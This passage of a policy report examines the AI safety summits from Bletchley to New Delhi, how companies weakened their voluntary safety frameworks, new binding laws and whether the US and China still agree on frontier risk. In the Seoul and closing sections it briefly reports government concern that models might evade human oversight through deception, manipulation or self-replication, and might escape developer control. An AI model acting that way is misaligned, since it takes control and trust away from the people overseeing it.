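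Companies have since rewritten many of these promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks for changes in what each commitment required. Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so these 230 were a little under half of all the changes. Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the changes. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure from its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

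Zhu's percentages are approximate. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, although Anthropic's own framework was in the sample, and no second person coded the texts independently. But Zhu checked every quotation against the documents, and other researchers can repeat the work.

The most serious change was to the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul promise has no exception for competitors. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it is not neutral, but Zhu also found that Anthropic loosened its unilateral commitments in a new version of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length.

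These studies examine what companies wrote, but it is harder to find out what they did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. It names only Anthropic and G42 as having promised to commission outside reviews. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design in its sample, partly because companies do not have to justify their safety decisions to anyone.

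Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring conduct. They scored 16 companies on the pledges that companies made to the White House from July 2023, using 30 indicators and what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. A company that scored zero might have had security measures that it kept secret. A high score is not evidence that the pledge made a difference, since a company may promise only what it already intended to do.

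### What the summit caused

Much of what supporters credit to Bletchley had begun before it. The safety institute grew out of an AI taskforce that Sunak's government had created months earlier. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. The G7 code and Biden's executive order both appeared on 30 October, two days before the Declaration. The table gives each result's earliest clear origin and a judgement of whether it would exist without the summit.

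| Result | Earliest clear origin | Likely without the summit? |
|---|---|---|
| British safety institute | Government taskforce, spring 2023 | Yes, in some form |
| American safety institute | Biden's executive order and the summit, autumn 2023 | Probably, perhaps later |
| Safety frameworks at a few leading companies | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Yes |
| Safety frameworks at 12 companies | Seoul summit, May 2024 | Doubtful |
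| Network of institutes | Testing statement, November 2023 | Doubtful |
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley, 2 November 2023 | Probably not |

The summit's influence is hardest to judge in the case of the American institute. Some commentators thought the United States had upstaged Britain by announcing it during the summit, while Martin suspected the summit had pushed a larger power to act. Both may be right. Biden's order required developers to report safety tests of their most advanced systems, so the government would soon have needed people who could understand the results. But the summit gave it a reason to announce something that week.

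The meeting contributed more to these actions than the Declaration did. Governments agreed on testing and on the scientific report in separate statements, and the network grew out of the smaller group that discussed testing. If the delegations had met without publishing a Declaration, Britain could still have launched its institute and asked Bengio to write a report. But the Declaration probably gave Bengio's report a broader mandate than Britain could have given it alone, because China and many developing countries endorsed a "shared scientific" understanding of the risks.

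### Binding law since 2023

Kyle got the chance to act on his criticism in July 2024, when Labour won the election and he became technology secretary. The party's manifesto had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues wrote that the government had yet to legislate, and suggested that it feared losing American investment. Kyle was now calling for "humility" towards companies that spend more on innovation than the British state does.

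The EU has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety framework. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and justify any material change within 30 days. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

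These laws are the best evidence for the "first step" view, because legislators took a document that companies had written voluntarily and attached penalties to it. But the summits were only partly responsible. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament added general-purpose systems in June 2023, before Bletchley. Legal force has not yet made revisions to the documents easier to follow. Zhu found that companies' accounts failed to identify 60% of changes before the Californian law took effect and 67% afterwards, although the difference means little with only three revisions before the law and five after it.

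Neither the AI Act nor the Californian law cites the Declaration by name, but the AI Act borrows its language. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, refers to "international approaches" that have drawn attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken word for word from the Declaration. A recital creates no duty, but it guides how officials and courts interpret the rules.

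### The Dumfries House Principles

Voluntary pledges have continued alongside these laws. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that President Trump gathered technology executives in September 2026 to sign a framework for regulating themselves. The same month, King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that organised the meeting, developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December.

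Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, summarises the principles. AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", people should remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The principles also call for caution with frontier AI, more fulfilling work and wider access to education. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes the phrase "potential existential risks", which the governments at Bletchley left out.

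In other respects the principles ask for less than earlier pledges. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that they do not prescribe a regulatory system. The foundation names contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but no signatories, and it announced no deadline or body to check compliance. The Seoul commitments required companies to publish something by a certain date, so METR could tell that eight of them had not. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes for a firmer result from governments, and told a parliamentary committee that week that he wanted world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester, during Britain's coming presidency of the group.

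To find out whether such pledges change conduct, researchers would need a record of what companies did beforehand and would have to compare them with similar companies that made no pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report after six months on what it did to meet each commitment. Zhu wants companies to list every material change to their frameworks, and outside reviewers could check whether staff follow the current version.

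The most convincing evidence that the promises led to action would be a company giving up revenue because a model had crossed a published threshold, particularly if a rival went ahead. Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos model in 2026 comes close. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and that the public got access only to a later model with safeguards. But Anthropic had its own safety policy before the Bletchley summit and might have done the same if no government had asked for a promise.

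## Whether rival governments stayed in agreement

Ritchie and colleagues point out that the Bletchley Declaration was the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China endorsed. The only later text from the summit series that both governments have endorsed came from New Delhi in February 2026, and it does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

### The argument over inviting China

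Sunak's party disagreed about China from the start. The day after he announced the summit, senior Conservative MPs urged him to invite Beijing so that rules on AI would have global support, as Devlin reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (2023). James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September, during a row over alleged spying in the House of Commons. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, wanted to exclude China because it was not part of the "free world".

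Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him the week before the summit asking him to withdraw China's invitation. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quotes her view that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". The Independent reported that she also said "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

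Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) explains why the invitation to China looked inconsistent. Britain had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network and had joined allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide wave of cyber-attacks in 2021. The Biden administration had also just tightened controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. A day later, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for countries to work together and opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Two days before the summit, Chatham House still thought China might withdraw at the last minute.

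Truss was probably right that Britain could not hold China to the Declaration, but nobody could hold any other government to it either. The security objection was also fairly weak. A general statement about risks gave away no secrets, and the British discussed testing, a more sensitive subject, in a smaller group without China. Her point about values is harder to answer. If the Chinese government wants AI for surveillance and control, it may mean something different by "human-centric". The best argument for inviting China is that a dangerous model could come from a Chinese developer as easily as from an American one, so an agreement among Western governments alone would cover only part of the problem.

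At the summit, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said that countries could compete vigorously and still "search for global solutions to global problems". Speaking on the same stage, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for collaboration to reduce the unintended harms of frontier models. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, also report that Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time. China therefore missed the session on testing but apparently not the whole day. Elon Musk called China's involvement "essential", and Gill judged that Sunak had withstood the controversy.

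### Whether Britain was the right host

Some critics objected to the forum itself. Britain chose which governments to invite, and the 28 that endorsed the Declaration were about one in seven of the United Nations' 193 members. Before the meeting, the Institute for Government (2023) noted that people were criticising the summit's "narrow cast list".

Hall and Ray welcomed the presence of Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and other developing countries, but found that few guests from outside government came from those countries. The organisers had told these guests about their places a month or less before the summit, while a British visa took three weeks on average. European and American research institutions, many with funding from large technology companies, filled much of the list. Hall and Ray suggested the summit might grow into something like the UN climate conferences, with open discussions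 alongside closed negotiations.

The case for the UN to lead is that AI affects every country and almost every country has a seat there. The UN can also get rivals to agree. In early 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which the governments at Seoul later welcomed. A permanent body would also have a steadier agenda than summits whose changing hosts each choose their own emphasis, as Britain did with its AI Safety Summit, France with its AI Action Summit and India with its AI Impact Summit.

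The main arguments for a group smaller than the UN are speed and expertise. The summit series had met four times by the time the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Few governments have frontier developers in their countries or staff who can test the models, and a text that must satisfy 193 governments is likely to be even more general than one that satisfied 28. The two forums can also work together. The governments that endorsed the Paris summit statement reaffirmed their commitment to starting the UN dialogue.

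### Seoul

Governments agreed to two main texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and reports often confuse them. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May. Both texts appear in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

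China endorsed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. The texts give no reason, but the leaders' declaration includes a pledge to "protect and promote democratic values", which Beijing would have found awkward. Brazil and Ireland are the only other Bletchley countries missing from the ministers' list, and Mexico and New Zealand are new to it.

The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and did not mention catastrophic harm. The ministers were much more specific, recognising that severe risks could come from a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might evade human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation", the last of which means copying and changing itself without permission. Their wording is closer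 to the leaked October draft of the Bletchley Declaration than to the milder final text.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates endorsed this language along with the Western governments, so support extended beyond rich democracies. The ministers' statement remains the most detailed government text on frontier risk from the summit series.

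### Paris

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such thresholds. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities, including narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, protecting jobs and making AI sustainable. One short paragraph on trust and safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises further work on "information integrity" and transparency. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

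China endorsed the statement, as did 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The EU's member states had voted unanimously for it four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse it, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette.

Britain said it did not sign the Paris text because it was too weak. A government spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street gave a slightly different reason, saying the text did not reflect the government's position on opportunity and security. A minister's letter that July,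 *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (2025), repeated the official reasons and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was unconvinced and found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain's later conduct supports his doubt. In 2026 it endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains less on global governance than the Paris statement and no more on national security. The United States also refused to sign in 2025 and agreed in 2026, which fits the suspicion that Britain was following its lead but does not prove it. According to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, the prime minister's spokesperson said Downing Street did not know the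 American reasons.

The US government gave no formal reasons, but Vice President JD Vance made his general view clear in his speech to the summit. Reuters reported that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he described as the title of a conference "a couple of years ago". He also said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). He argued that excessive caution holds back innovation and gives governments an excuse for censorship, and used the EU's Digital Services Act as an example.

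Vance reasonably argued that precaution can also harm people, for example by delaying a medical tool. But this was a better argument against European law than against the statement in front of him, which restricted nothing. He also warned governments that partnering with authoritarian states for cheap technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported. Even so, the US signed a statement alongside China a year later.

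### New Delhi

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration: 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. They include the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia. Costa Rica and Guatemala soon joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list.

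The governments organised the declaration around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and wider access to AI. The theme closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI". Under that heading they recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. They also say that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better. They use the word "voluntary" ten times and do not mention misuse, loss of control, frontier models or the earlier summits.

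The New Delhi declaration's wording helps explain why Washington could accept it. The Paris statement called for AI that was "inclusive", "sustainable" and based on human rights, but the New Delhi text contains none of those terms. Negotiators had finished nearly all of it well before the summit. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version. Even so, the declaration came out a day later than most people expected. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

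| Summit | US | China | UK | EU | Catastrophic harm or loss of control in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: "catastrophic" harm and "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Leaders' text: no. Ministers' text: yes, as "severe risks" and evading human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
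| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Did the wider agenda help or hurt?

Agreement on frontier risk may have broken down as the agenda widened. In 2023 the United States and China both accepted that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and no later summit text endorsed by both countries has included such a statement. The change at New Delhi extended beyond the declaration. TIME reported that same month that the United States had withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report, a project it had backed at Bletchley.

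A more favourable reading is that a wider agenda kept more governments involved. The number of countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 89 by the end of February 2026. Many of them have no frontier developers and are more concerned with electricity, skills and access to computing than with AI systems escaping human control. China did not sign the Seoul texts but returned when the French broadened the subject, and the United States returned in New Delhi. On this view, it is worth keeping rivals in the habit of meeting, even if they agree only on a bland text, because they may need that habit in an emergency.

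Neither reading fits every row of the table. The ministers at Seoul covered innovation, inclusion and the environment as well as safety, yet they wrote the strongest passage on loss of control in the series, so a broad agenda does not have to push out frontier risk. Paris is harder to square with the favourable reading, because the French widened the agenda and lost the signatures of the United States and Britain, two of the Bletchley countries that matter most to frontier AI. Hall and Ray suggested in 2023 that governments might agree more easily on distant risks than on "fractious" present ones such as election disinformation and copyright. They wanted later summits to take up the present harms anyway, and the American and British refusals suggest they were right about the difficulty.

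Changes of government and host probably explain the move away from frontier risk better than the breadth of the agenda does. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit, and France and India both wanted to attract investment. Four summits are too few to separate these causes with confidence. The group of endorsing governments grew as its texts dropped frontier risk, so the number of endorsers is a poor measure of agreement on the dangers the Declaration described.

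The summit texts also show only part of what governments believe. A government can take loss of control seriously in its own testing and still leave it out of a declaration to satisfy the host, or it can accept a sentence about it and do nothing. Britain, for example, kept testing models for dangerous capabilities while the texts stopped mentioning them.

### Talks outside the summits

The United States and China also dealt directly with each other on AI after Bletchley. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) reports that by January 2025 the two governments had supported UN resolutions on AI, held one round of official talks and agreed to limit the use of AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries, known as Track II dialogues, had also become more common.

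The nuclear understanding is narrower than anything in the summit texts, but it addresses a specific way AI could contribute to a catastrophe. It suggests that the two rivals can agree on extreme risks when the subject is precise and the harm would fall on both. But all of these steps date from Biden's presidency, so they are not evidence of what his successor will accept.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find where their positions overlap. They recommended that official talks cover how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from non-state groups. They also suggested technical discussions on reliability and on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They left out subjects that either side would find too sensitive, so their list covers the areas where agreement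 would be easiest, which may not be where it matters most.

The UN's first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, spoke there for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition. He wanted AI to be "firmly anchored" in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. These concerns are closer to the open letter that campaigners sent Sunak in 2023 than to the Declaration's agenda on frontier risk. A larger forum also does not remove the disagreement over surveillance, which some governments at the UN regard as a legitimate use of AI.

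Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are using AI for innovation and social progress, and developing and using AI reliably and responsibly. Frontier risk could come under the second priority, but it is not a priority of its own. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, in charge of carrying out these aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Her experience running a laboratory that many governments fund together could help if the summit returns to joint research on safety.

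Britain may get another chance to broker an agreement on AI during its coming G20 presidency, when Andy Burnham wants leaders to adopt one. The group includes every government in the table and is small enough to negotiate a specific text. But Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. Britain can propose wording, as it did in 2023, but it has little leverage to get Washington or Beijing to accept it.

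### What restored agreement would look like

The minimum agreement would be a text that the United States and China both endorse and that names at least one severe risk from frontier AI. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it names no such risk. The Seoul ministers' statement does name one, but China did not endorse it. If governments at Geneva or the G20 repeated the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm, they would only restore the position of 2023, but this would still be informative because the present American government has never endorsed such a sentence at a summit.

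A shared definition of "severe" would be better evidence of agreement than shared wording. The Seoul ministers intended to work out which capabilities are severe enough to need safeguards. Chinese and American officials could take up that task with a single case, such as a model that gives a non-expert substantial help in making a biological weapon. If they agreed on what such a model could do and how to test for it, each side could check whether the other meant the same thing by "severe".

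The most convincing sign of continued agreement would be actions that put a government at some disadvantage. For instance, China might join the network of government testing institutes, or the two governments might agree to warn each other when an AI system escapes its developer's control. Such a warning would embarrass the government that gave it and might reveal something about its most advanced models, so neither side would be likely to send one just for show.
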